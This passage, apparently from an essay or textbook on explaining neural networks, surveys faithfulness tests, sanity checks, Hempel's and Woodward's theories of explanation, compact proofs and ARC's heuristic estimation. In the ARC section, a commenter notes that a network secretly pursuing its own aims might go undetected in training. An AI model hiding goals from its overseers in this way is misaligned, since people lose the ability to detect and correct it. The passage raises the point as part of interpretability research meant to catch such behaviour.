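so an explanation that raised accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent would score one third. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

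That second answer refutes the stated principle. Prediction can refute a claim about what an output depends on, but it may not detect a false account of the steps in between, such as the claim that the small network counts 1s. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict, a weaker requirement than explanatory faithfulness.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model replacing a human reader as the predictor can make its predictions without relying on the explanation. Comparing the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation, as Mayne and colleagues do, partly corrects for what it could have guessed anyway.

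One successful prediction may also be luck. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested descriptions of what single weights do in language models. In ordinary models, the descriptions of a few per cent of the weights passed one check on unseen text, but almost none held up when the researchers repeated the check on ten separate samples. In models trained to have few non-zero weights, a sizeable share held up.

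Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested explanations by editing prompts. Given code containing a function randomNum(max, min), the language model Gemma-3-27B often gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is really 2 to 11. One explanation was that the names "max" and "min" caused the error. The researchers renamed them "a" and "b", and the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. If the error rate had stayed the same, the explanation would have failed.

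They then tested whether three tools that read a model's activations would help another AI model predict the results of such experiments. The predictor saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and could consult a tool up to five times. It predicted no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone, for either of the two models studied. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but rarely connected them. One tool's outputs explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. The tools' descriptions may still have been true, but they did not help predict what an edit would do.

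### Randomizing the weights

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly influenced a network's output. They compared maps of trained networks with maps of untrained networks that had the same design but random weights. For several kinds of map, the two were strikingly similar (described in Schuster and Boge, *How can we trust opaque systems?*, 2025). A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that looks the same for both networks cannot show what the trained one learned.

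Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A language model then describes each feature in words, and the description scores well if it helps a model pick out where in a text the feature is active.

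Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, but for smaller models the trained versions scored higher. A control in which words had no consistent encoding scored close to chance.

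These results show that a high score alone does not establish that a feature reflects something the network learned. The descriptions may still be true, because a random network still passes on information about the current word, which a description can correctly identify. Heap and colleagues found that features of randomized models tended to respond to one or a few words, while those of trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers. *SAEBench* (2025) similarly compared trained and random versions of a Pythia model with a billion weights. The trained version scored only slightly higher on descriptions but clearly higher on most tests that used labelled examples, although the random version scored higher on one of them.

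Researchers can also randomize the tool instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept parts of the autoencoder at or near random starting values and trained the rest. These partly trained versions scored 0.87 for their descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. From these scores alone, a researcher could hardly tell which autoencoder had been free to learn its features.

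### Planting a mechanism

For most networks nobody knows the right explanation, but researchers can test explanation methods on artificial data for which they do know it. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations by adding together about 20 features at a time from a set of 3,200, then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the features they found were common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them, so reproducing the activations is not a sufficient test.

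Geng, Zhang and colleagues used planted mechanisms to check how researchers score circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026). A circuit is a part of a network that supposedly does a particular job. To score one, researchers replace the signals outside it, for instance with signals from another prompt, and measure how closely the output still matches the intact network's output. Geng and colleagues took ten small networks with known circuits and swapped some of each circuit's components for others without changing its size. They then checked how often each altered circuit gave the same answers as the intact network on 100 new prompts.

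When the researchers compared altered circuits in pairs, the one that did worse on the new prompts got the better score in 0.7 to 16.3 per cent of cases, depending on the network. Sometimes an altered circuit scored better than the known mechanism while reproducing less of the network's behaviour. When the researchers replaced the outside signals with zeros, the worse circuit got the better score in about 70 per cent of pairs for two of the networks. Among circuits that four automatic methods had found in ordinary language models, the worse circuit scored better in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs. Here "worse" means worse at reproducing answers, so even the better circuit might not be the one the network uses.

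If a method misses a planted mechanism, it is unreliable in at least that case. Finding the mechanism is weaker evidence that the method is reliable, because a planted mechanism may be easier to find than a learned one. Karvonen and colleagues got no help with naturally occurring behaviours from kinds of tool that had all helped in earlier studies where researchers planted a behaviour through extra training.

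### When many explanations pass

Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a theory when it fits rival theories equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations of very small networks by testing a huge number of candidates. Their first network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first", and answer 1 if either holds.

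In one of their two searches, Méloux and colleagues started with circuits. They ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each of these, they looked for ways to read every unit as a logical step, such as AND or OR, that agreed with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

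In the other search, the researchers started with two algorithms and looked for units whose activations could represent each algorithm's intermediate values. A match between units and values, called an alignment map, passed if intervening on those units changed the network's output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had maps that passed, 159 in total.

Larger networks had more competing explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of successful maps rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks. In a network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

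Some of these rival explanations may not be a problem. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but a network could carry the same information in two places, and then both explanations would be partly right. XOR also has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. But two different algorithms also passed the same intervention test, which is harder to dismiss, although such tests can give false positives. Preferring the smallest circuits still left more than one candidate.

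The XOR result is a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument about the ur-explanation. They argue that each network has only one, and that an explanation is probably close to it if it predicts the activations at every layer and the interventions succeed, because its success would otherwise be almost a miracle. But tens of thousands of readings agree with the XOR network's activations, so agreement there is not surprising. The argument may work better for a large model with varied tasks, where a wrong explanation has many more ways to fail, but nobody can search such a model exhaustively to check.

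When several explanations make the same predictions, how much the choice between them matters depends on what people want from an explanation. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. Similarly, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions. But someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs needs evidence that rules out other algorithms.

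### Agreement between methods

Schuster and Boge suggest looking for robust explanations. First, each method should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different ones. Randomizing the network's weights is one way to check that explanations differ when they should. Then several methods with the same goal should agree when they explain the same case, but not when they explain different cases. Popular methods often fail these tests, and Schuster and Boge cite research in which LIME and SHAP rarely agreed.

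Whether agreement between methods is evidence of truth depends on how their errors are related. Suppose two methods each select the most important of ten features, and each is right half the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other nine features, both select the right one with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and both select the same wrong one with probability 9 × (1/18)² = 1/36. So when they agree, they are right nine times out of ten. But if a shared flaw makes them err together and select the same wrong feature, they always agree, and their agreement is right only half the time.

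LIME and SHAP share some weaknesses because both only change the inputs and observe the outputs, and Slack and colleagues fooled both. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not guarantee correctness. The studies they cite show that inconsistent explanations deserve less trust, but not how much trust consistent ones deserve. Schuster and Boge suggest measuring this on benchmarks where the correct explanation is known. Until somebody does, agreement between a method that changes inputs and one that changes activations should count for more than agreement between LIME and SHAP, because the first two are less likely to make the same mistake.

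## Can a network's output be explained by deducing it?

Anyone with a network's weights and an input can calculate the output, and every correct calculation gives the same result. Hempel held that scientists explain an event by deducing it from laws and particular facts. The calculation looks like such a deduction, and if it is one, it explains the output whether or not LIME and SHAP agree. But the calculation may not contain any laws, and some valid deductions explain nothing.

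### Laws, facts and probabilities

Hempel set out a deductive-nomological explanation as a list of premises with a conclusion below them:

L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ (general laws)

C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (particular facts)

therefore E (a description of what happened)

"Nomological" roughly means "lawful". Besides being true and testable, the premises must include a law that the deduction needs. In the ball bearing example, the law is that magnets attract steel.

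Not every true generalization is a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* repeats Hempel's example that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald. Even if true, this generalization does not explain why any one member is bald. By contrast, "all gases expand when heated under constant pressure" helps explain why a particular gas expanded. Hempel never found a satisfactory definition of a law, and no later definition has won general acceptance.

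For Hempel, a deduction helps us understand an event because it shows that we should have expected it. He extended this idea to laws that give only probabilities. If people with a streptococcus infection very probably recover when they take penicillin, and Jones had the infection and took penicillin, we should have expected him to recover. Hempel called this an inductive-statistical explanation. The premises do not guarantee the conclusion, but they must make it highly probable. Further information can undo such an explanation, whereas a valid deduction stays valid whatever premises we add. If we learn that Jones had a penicillin-resistant strain, for example, we should no longer have expected him to recover.

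### The flagpole and the hexed salt

When the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length

s = h / tan θ.

When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and the pole's height explains the shadow's length. But as with the pendulum, we can also deduce the height h from the shadow's length s and the sun's angle θ, since h = s × tan θ. This deduction uses the same laws and meets the same conditions, yet nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height.

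In Henry Kyburg's example, a witch hexes some table salt by touching it with her wand, then puts it in water. All hexed salt dissolves in water and this salt is hexed, so it follows that it dissolves. The premises are true, but the hex has nothing to do with why the salt dissolves. Wesley Salmon concluded that irrelevant premises ruin an explanation even though they do no harm to an argument.

The obvious reason these explanations fail is that an explanation should cite causes, and neither the shadow nor the hex caused what it supposedly explains. Hempel thought causation itself needed explaining in terms of regularities, so he did not want to take it for granted. But the two examples suggest that a regularity and a deduction are not enough to establish whether one fact is relevant to another.

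### Explaining more with fewer patterns

Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher tried to solve these problems without starting from causes. Friedman argued that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of laws we have to accept independently. Kitcher found technical faults in Friedman's version and proposed counting argument patterns instead. An argument pattern is an argument with blanks, together with instructions for filling them. For example, a physicist can put masses, positions and velocities into Newton's laws to derive the orbits of planets, the paths of projectiles and the tides.

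On Kitcher's theory, a derivation explains something if it belongs to the set that best unifies what scientists believe. The best set derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns of argument. The instructions for filling in a pattern must also be strict, or a pattern like "if p then q; p; so q" would cover almost everything.

This seems to solve the flagpole problem. We already explain the sizes of poles, mountains and animals by how they came into being and what has happened to them since. Adding a second pattern that derives sizes from shadows would give us no new conclusions, and replacing the first pattern with it would lose many, because plenty of objects cast no shadow. Similarly, a pattern that covers all salt makes one for hexed salt unnecessary.

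The planets are a harder case for Kitcher. With Newton's laws, an astronomer can derive where Mars is today from where it will be next year as easily as the reverse. The two patterns use the same kinds of premises and seem equally unifying. But we normally think Mars's present position and motion help explain where it will be next year, not the other way around.

### Deducing the category of a mammogram

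Erasmus and colleagues apply the deductive-nomological theory to the network that sorts mammograms by tissue density. The network is a ResNet-18, a standard design for classifying images. It has 17 convolution layers, which slide small grids of weights across the image, and a final layer that connects to every unit of the layer before it. Their explanation of why the network put a scan in the "dense" category would deduce the category from premises that list every weight, every connection, the numbers that encode the scan, and the rule that the network picks the most probable category.

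A standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the deduction would be very long. Erasmus and colleagues do not think the length matters. According to their indefeasibility thesis, making an explanation more complex never makes the phenomenon less explainable. If E follows from a law L and some facts, it still follows when we replace L with several more detailed laws that together entail L.

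The small four-input network shows what such a deduction looks like. Take the input (1, 0, 0, 0):

1. Only the first input is non-zero, so the sums in the first hidden layer are the first row of W₁, which is (1, −1, 0, 0). ReLU turns the −1 into 0, which gives h = (1, 0, 0, 0).
2. In the same way, the sums in the second hidden layer are the first row of W₂, (1, −1, 1, 0), and k = (1, 0, 1, 0).
3. The final value is y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. This is more than 0, so the answer is 0.

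The network has 36 weights, but only ten contributed to this output. The other 26 multiplied zeros, so we could change them to any numbers without affecting the output. If we listed all 36 weights as premises, 26 would be as irrelevant as the witch's wand. Erasmus and colleagues reply to the salt example that irrelevant additions make an explanation worse without stopping it from being one. They also say that the complexity of an accurate network is not irrelevant in this way. That may be true of the network's performance as a whole, but some weights are irrelevant to some outputs.

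A much shorter deduction is also possible. Whenever the input is (1, 0, 0, 0), the network outputs 0. The input is (1, 0, 0, 0), so the network outputs 0. Both premises are true and testable, and the first covers every run of the network on this input. If a generalization about a single network can count as a law, this one seems to qualify. But the deduction explains almost nothing about why the output is 0.

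### Does complexity never matter?

Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts the indefeasibility thesis for the theories that Erasmus and colleagues discuss, but points out that they left out unification. Complexity matters on Kitcher's unification theory, because an explanation should derive many kinds of conclusions from few premises. The mammogram network only classifies breast tissue, and the premises needed to derive its output include a huge number of weights that nobody can derive from a smaller set of principles. Prasetya concludes that the network is not explainable on this theory.

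Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that a derivation from a less unifying set is still an explanation, just not as good a one. But the derivation of a flagpole's height from its shadow also belongs to a less unifying set, so it would count as an explanation too, and Kitcher's theory would no longer rule it out as it was meant to.

Erasmus and Brunet also argue that AI research has unifying patterns. The ResNet-18 design can sort images into more than 1,000 categories, and researchers train many different networks with gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights to reduce error. This reply is better, but it changes what is being explained. These patterns help explain how networks come to classify images, while a patient wants to know why the network classified her scan as dense.

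### Are the weights laws, and can anyone check them?

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez objects that the deduction contains no laws. Hempel required laws to be general and ruled out statements that merely summarize a finite number of particular facts. A description of a trained network is such a summary, because it lists the values of individual weights, such as 0.3 and −1.2.

The weights could instead count as particular facts, like the planets' masses when an astronomer calculates an orbit. The laws would then be whatever physical laws ensure that the computer multiplies and adds correctly. This fits Hempel's schema, but the same laws apply to every program on that computer, so everything distinctive about the network is in the particular facts. The rest of the deduction is mathematics, and whether theorems about whole classes of networks can explain anything is a separate question.

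Páez is right that weights are not laws in Hempel's sense, but the deduction may still explain something, because philosophers disagree about whether explanations require laws. For example, biologists often use Mendel's law of segregation, under which each of an organism's two versions of a gene has an even chance of ending up in a given sperm or egg cell. The law has exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers still count such generalizations as laws, while others, including James Woodward, think they can explain without being laws.

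Páez also argues that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers. Many different settings can perform equally well, so we cannot tell which one produced an output, and therefore cannot know whether an explanation that cites the weights is true.

We can see the problem in the small network. If we swap the first two columns of W₁, the first two hidden units trade places, but the final value stays the same for every input because the first two rows of W₂ are identical. No experiment with inputs and outputs could distinguish the two versions. But anyone who has the file can see whether the first row of W₁ is (1, −1, 0, 0) or (−1, 1, 0, 0). The difficulty is in inferring weights from data or behaviour, which the owner of a network does not need to do.

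Researchers routinely work from the weights. For example, the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes programs that take a network's weights and estimate how it will behave. Páez's objection does apply to outsiders, such as a patient or a customer who can only use a model over the internet. They have to trust what the owner tells them. But the owner could solve this access problem by releasing the weights.

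Páez adds that we could not tell from the weights how the input features affect the output, because each feature's effect depends on the others. Erasmus and colleagues would call this a problem of understanding, and their thesis allows for it.

Holmberg (2022) raises a different objection in *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, which is that a neural network cannot produce a deductive-nomological explanation because it learns from examples and has no falsifiable theory behind it. This is a good objection if we want the network to explain why the animal in a photograph is a tiger. But we can still explain why the network labelled the photograph "tiger", because a person can deduce that label without the network having a theory of tigers.

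Two of Holmberg's examples show how much the usefulness of a deduction can vary. An image classifier labelled a komodo dragon as a snake, with a probability of 24 per cent. We could derive the 24 per cent from the weights without mentioning the animal's tail, which highlighting methods picked out as a possible reason for the mistake. The same classifier labelled a horse as a great dane. It could only choose from a fixed list of labels that did not include "horse". From this alone, without using any of the weights, we can deduce that it would not answer "horse".

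The inductive-statistical theory helps less with single outputs. When the mammogram network only had to separate dense from non-dense tissue, it agreed with experts 87 per cent of the time in testing and 94 per cent in clinical use. Citing the 94 per cent figure to explain why it agreed with the expert on a particular scan only repeats that the network is reliable, as Páez argues about such figures. Erasmus and colleagues use the theory to explain the accuracy itself, treating details of the training procedure as the statistical laws. Páez objects that Hempel meant the theory to explain individual events, and that it is unclear how details of training could be laws.

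### Inputs that guarantee the output

Some computer scientists look for deductions that leave out irrelevant inputs. An abductive explanation of an output is a set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. The set must also be minimal, which means that dropping any value from it would lose the guarantee. This requirement would exclude the hex from an explanation of why hexed salt dissolves, because salt dissolves whether or not a witch has touched it.

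As we saw, changing any one input to the small network changes its answer. For (1, 0, 0, 0), where the answer is 0, the four possible changes are:

| Input | Pairs that match | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | both | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | both | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | neither | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | neither | 1 |

We therefore cannot leave out any of the four values. The only abductive explanation is that the first value is 1 and the other three are 0, which is correct but just repeats the input. The same is true of all sixteen inputs, because flipping one value always changes whether its pair matches. None of these explanations mentions pairs, which we need to know about to understand the network.

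Other functions have much shorter abductive explanations. Suppose a function outputs 1 only if all four inputs are 1. For (1, 0, 0, 0), its output is again 0, but now any one of the three zeros guarantees this by itself. The output therefore has three abductive explanations of one value each, and whoever explains it has to choose between them.

The bank's refusal of a loan also has a short explanation. Among the nine applications in the earlier table, all three with the applicant's income of 4 score less than the 25 points the bank requires, so this income guarantees a refusal whatever the debt. Her debt of 5 doesn't guarantee a refusal, because someone with that debt and an income of 5 gets the loan. Her income is therefore the only abductive explanation, although LIME gave debt almost as much weight. Such a guarantee always depends on which inputs we allow. If we also allow a debt of 3,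 an applicant with that debt and an income of 4 scores 28 and gets the loan, so the explanation has to include both income and debt.

When a photograph has thousands of pixels, nobody can try every combination of values for the pixels left out of an explanation. A program instead has to prove the guarantee from the network's weights, which can be very hard if the network is large.

### Shorter proofs

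Understanding a network can make a proof about it much shorter. Suppose each of the small network's four inputs can be any whole number from 0 to 199, which gives 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, possible combinations. We could prove that the network still compares the pairs correctly by running it on every combination, but we can also use what we know about how it works.

Let p be the difference between the first two inputs and q the difference between the last two, ignoring signs. The activations of the first two hidden units add up to p, and those of the other two add up to q. The first two rows of W₂ are identical, and so are the last two, so everything after the first layer depends only on p and q:

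y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

Geiger and colleagues give a formula of the same form for their larger network. There are three cases:

- If both pairs match, p and q are 0, so y is 0 and the answer is 1.
- If exactly one pair matches, y is 0.01 times the other pair's difference. This is more than 0, so the answer is 0.
- If neither pair matches, call the smaller difference a and the larger one b. The sum inside ReLU is 0.01b − 1.99a. Since b is at most 199 and a is at least 1, this is never more than 1.99 − 1.99 = 0. So y is 0 and the answer is 1.

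The network is right every time. The proof also shows where it would start to fail. For the input (1, 0, 200, 0), neither pair matches, but y is 2 − 1.99 = 0.01, and the network wrongly outputs 0.

We could make the proof even shorter by keeping only the last case, where neither pair matches. This case covers 99.0 per cent of the inputs, so it guarantees an accuracy of at least 99.0 per cent. Such a guarantee is called a lower bound, and it is tight if it is close to the true accuracy.

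| Proof | Work needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1.6 billion runs | 100% |
| Use all three cases | a few lines of algebra | 100% |
| Use only the last case | one line of algebra | 99.0% |
| Run a million different inputs | a million runs | 0.06% |

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues applied this idea to transformers with a single attention layer, trained to pick the largest of several numbers. The researchers wrote proofs that used different amounts of knowledge about how the networks worked, and found preliminary evidence that more knowledge allowed shorter proofs. They also found that they could grade how faithful an explanation was by the tightness of the bound.

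In the general method Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe, a program called a verifier receives the network's weights and an explanation, and tries to prove the highest accuracy it can with the least computation. The verifier must assume the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something open. A poor explanation therefore leads to a weak guarantee or a long proof, but not to a false guarantee.

This worst-case reasoning makes the method hard to extend to larger networks. An explanation of a trained network usually leaves many small errors with no apparent pattern. If there are a hundred errors of 0.01 each, a proof must allow for a total error of 1, even though errors with random signs would typically add up to only about 0.1. Gross and colleagues identified the build-up of such errors as a key obstacle. They also could not shorten one part of the proof by much, and their proofs led to no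 qualitatively new insights into the networks. Follow-up papers appeared in 2024 and 2025, but the original demonstration used networks much simpler than the language models in use, which have many layers of several kinds.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with claims about what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported their work, takes this approach. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes ARC's aim as combining interpretability with formal verification, using mathematical explanations instead of ones in ordinary language. A heuristic explanation estimates what a network will do from its structure, treating quantities as unrelated unless a connection between them is known.

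The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a network produces some output only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for about one input in a million. The output therefore occurs for about one input in 10¹⁸, and estimating this probability by running the network on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ of them. But if we know the three conditions, we can estimate the probability of each separately with about a million inputs, or 3 million in all, and multiply the results.

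The multiplication is correct only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the output would occur for one input in a million, which is a trillion times as often as if they were independent. New information can therefore overturn a heuristic explanation, just as learning about the resistant strain overturned the explanation of Jones's recovery. This makes a heuristic explanation more like Hempel's inductive-statistical explanations than his deductive ones, even though it starts from the network's structure.

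*ARC progress update* (2025) reports that ARC made it a specific goal that year to do better than random sampling. ARC's researchers conjecture that whenever we can estimate something about a network by running it on random inputs, we can estimate it at least as well by a calculation that uses the network's structure. They call this the matching sampling principle. The summary of an ARC talk, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

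For example, if a single unit's weighted sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, we can use calculus to find its exact average activation after ReLU without running any inputs. The average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. If we instead averaged the activation over 10,000 random inputs, we would usually get within about 0.01 of this value.

In May 2026, ARC published a method for whole networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain layered network like the small one, and a wide MLP has many units in each layer. The method estimates the network's average output over random inputs without running the network. For wide networks, it was more accurate than sampling both in theory and in experiments.

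These networks had random weights and had not been trained, so they had no learned behaviour to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls the result an early step. The Center says that to explain trained networks, its researchers still need tools that detect structure as training adds it to the weights and use it to improve the estimates. The result also concerns an average, so it would not explain why the network called a particular patient's scan dense.

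ARC wants to use such estimates to find out how often a network would do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in a test. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that if a network secretly pursued its own aims, this might not affect its performance in training. The explanation would have to cover this behaviour while leaving out countless other details that don't affect performance. An ARC researcher replied that in 2026 the centre had much clearer answers to most of the questions under discussion than it had in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting ones. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director calls the search for such explanations "an ambitious bet".

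## Can one part of a network be changed on its own?

Causal theories have a simple answer to the flagpole problem, which is that the pole causes the shadow and not the other way around. To apply such a theory to a network, we first need to know whether anything inside it can be a cause, and philosophers disagree about this.

### Marks and signals

In Wesley Salmon's transmission theory, a causal process can carry a mark, or its own structure, continuously through space and time. A sound wave can do this, but a moving shadow can't. A causal interaction happens when two processes meet and change each other. For instance, noise-cancelling headphones work because a sound wave meets its inverted copy, and we explain the silence by citing the two waves and their meeting. Phil Dowe later restated the theory in terms of conserved quantities such as energy and momentum.

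Erasmus and colleagues apply Salmon's theory to the network that sorts mammograms. They count inputting the scan and each layer's operations as causal processes, and the signals between units as causal interactions. They leave out the electronics because they think an explanation can take the hardware for granted unless a classification turns out to depend on it.

Páez replies that this talk of causes is "purely analogical". Numbers pass between the units, and a number is not a physical quantity that could carry a mark. The real causal processes are electrical events in the computer, and each run of the program may use different physical parts. Páez sees no way to match these events with the network's mathematical operations.

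If a network is a mathematical function, Páez is right, because a function contains no causes. But a patient who asks about her scan is asking about a particular run on a particular computer. During that run, the computer stores each activation in memory, and the software has to keep track of its location to calculate the next layer. So the numbers can be matched with physical states. Tomorrow's run will use different memory cells, but that doesn't matter, just as a letter has the same effect whichever van delivers it.

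Transmission theories have a different difficulty with units that send nothing. For the input (0, 0, 1, 1), every hidden unit in the small four-input network has an activation of 0, and the answer is 1. If the first hidden unit had been 1 instead, the answer would have been 0, so its inactivity made a difference. But at the level of units and signals, it sent no signal that could count as a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, process theories like Salmon's also don't count a gardener's failure to water a plant as a cause of its death. James Woodward's interventionist theory does, because the plant would have lived if the gardener had watered it.

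Páez suggests that a theory like Woodward's would suit networks better because it doesn't require physical marks. Erasmus and colleagues set Woodward's theory aside because it requires explanations to be deeper or more satisfying, which they regard as a matter of an explanation's quality. Their objection is to his standard for a good explanation and doesn't address his account of causes.

### Woodward's four conditions

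A falling barometer is a reliable sign of a storm, but nobody can prevent a storm by holding the needle up. Low air pressure causes both. On Woodward's theory, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, and the theory depends on saying carefully what an intervention is. The encyclopedia entry, which Woodward wrote, gives four conditions:

1. The intervention alone determines the value of X. If we clamp the needle, air pressure no longer moves it.
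2. The intervention does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. A doctor who hands out a useless pill breaks this condition if patients recover because they expect to.
3. Nothing that affects Y by a route bypassing X causes the intervention. An experimenter who looked at the air pressure before setting the needle would find that low settings went with storms.
4. The intervention leaves the other causes of Y as they were, except for those on the path from the intervention through X to Y.

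An intervention that meets these conditions is surgical, so any change in Y must have come through X. In Woodward's view, an explanation should also let us work out how the outcome would have differed if the factors it cites had been different.

Nobody has to carry out the intervention. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but anything massive enough to move the moon might also disturb the tides directly, which would break the second condition. Woodward thinks the causal claim is still true, because we can use Newton's theory to work out what the tides would do if the moon's pull alone changed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defines an intervention more simply, as replacing the equation that normally determines X with "X = x" and leaving every other equation alone. He doesn't ask how anyone could do this.

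We can do the same with the small network. For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0), the second is (1, 0, 1, 0), and the final value of 0.01 gives the answer 0. If we set the first hidden unit to 0 and let the rest of the calculation run, the second layer becomes (0, 0, 0, 0), the final value becomes 0, and the answer changes to 1. In Woodward's terms, the unit is a total cause of the answer, because changing it changes the answer by some route.

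The first hidden unit is not a direct cause of the final value. To test for direct causation, we hold every other variable fixed, including those in between. If we hold the second layer at (1, 0, 1, 0), the final value stays at 0.01 whatever we do to the first hidden unit.

A unit can also be a cause along one route without being a total cause. The first hidden unit affects the final value by two routes. It adds 1 through the first unit of the second layer and subtracts 0.99 through the third. If the last weights were −1 instead of −0.99, the two effects would cancel and changing the unit would never change the answer, so it would not be a total cause. But if we held the third unit at 0, raising the first hidden unit from 0 to 1 would raise the final value from 0 to 1. Woodward calls such a unit a contributing cause along a route.

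### Scrambling a network's attention

In 2019, two groups of researchers intervened on attention weights to find out whether they explain a network's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly studied recurrent networks, a design that transformers have since largely replaced. Such a network reads a text in both directions and computes a hidden state, a row of numbers, for each word. The attention layer gives the hidden states s₁, s₂, …, sₙ the weights a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, which add up to 1, and the network makes its prediction from the weighted average

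a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ.

Jain and Wallace first checked whether words with high attention were also the words whose removal changed the output most. For film reviews, the correlation between the two rankings averaged about 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. For newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, it was 0.05 for one class and 0.14 for the other.

For each text, they then shuffled the attention weights at random 100 times, kept the hidden states unchanged, and recorded how much the output changed. One review called a film "a waste of time". The network scored it 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), with high attention on "waste". Shuffling the weights typically changed the score by 0.006.

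Jain and Wallace also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would change the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 when the task was answering questions. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and can't exceed 0.69. For many texts, the search found weights that came close to that maximum. For the film review, it found weights that favoured "was" over "waste" and gave the same score. They concluded that a picture of the original weights is misleading, because "was" and "waste" could not both be responsible for the output.

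Scrambling a network's attention did change its output in one case, when the network correctly picked out hospital records of patients with diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few telling words in such records determine the classification.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights instead of rearranging them. They set some weights to zero, scaled up the others so that they again added up to 1, and checked whether the network's decision changed. They tested four network designs on one set of questions sorted by topic and three sets of reviews. In one test, they compared removing the highest weight with removing another chosen at random. The results tentatively favoured attention, but in many cases neither removal changed the decision. Grimsley and colleagues report that in some cases more than 90 per cent of the weights could be removed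 without any effect. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" which parts of a text matter, and that rankings based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, often predict this better.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose each hidden state is a single number, and the network calls a review positive if the weighted average is above 0:

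| Hidden states | Average with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Average with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.93 |
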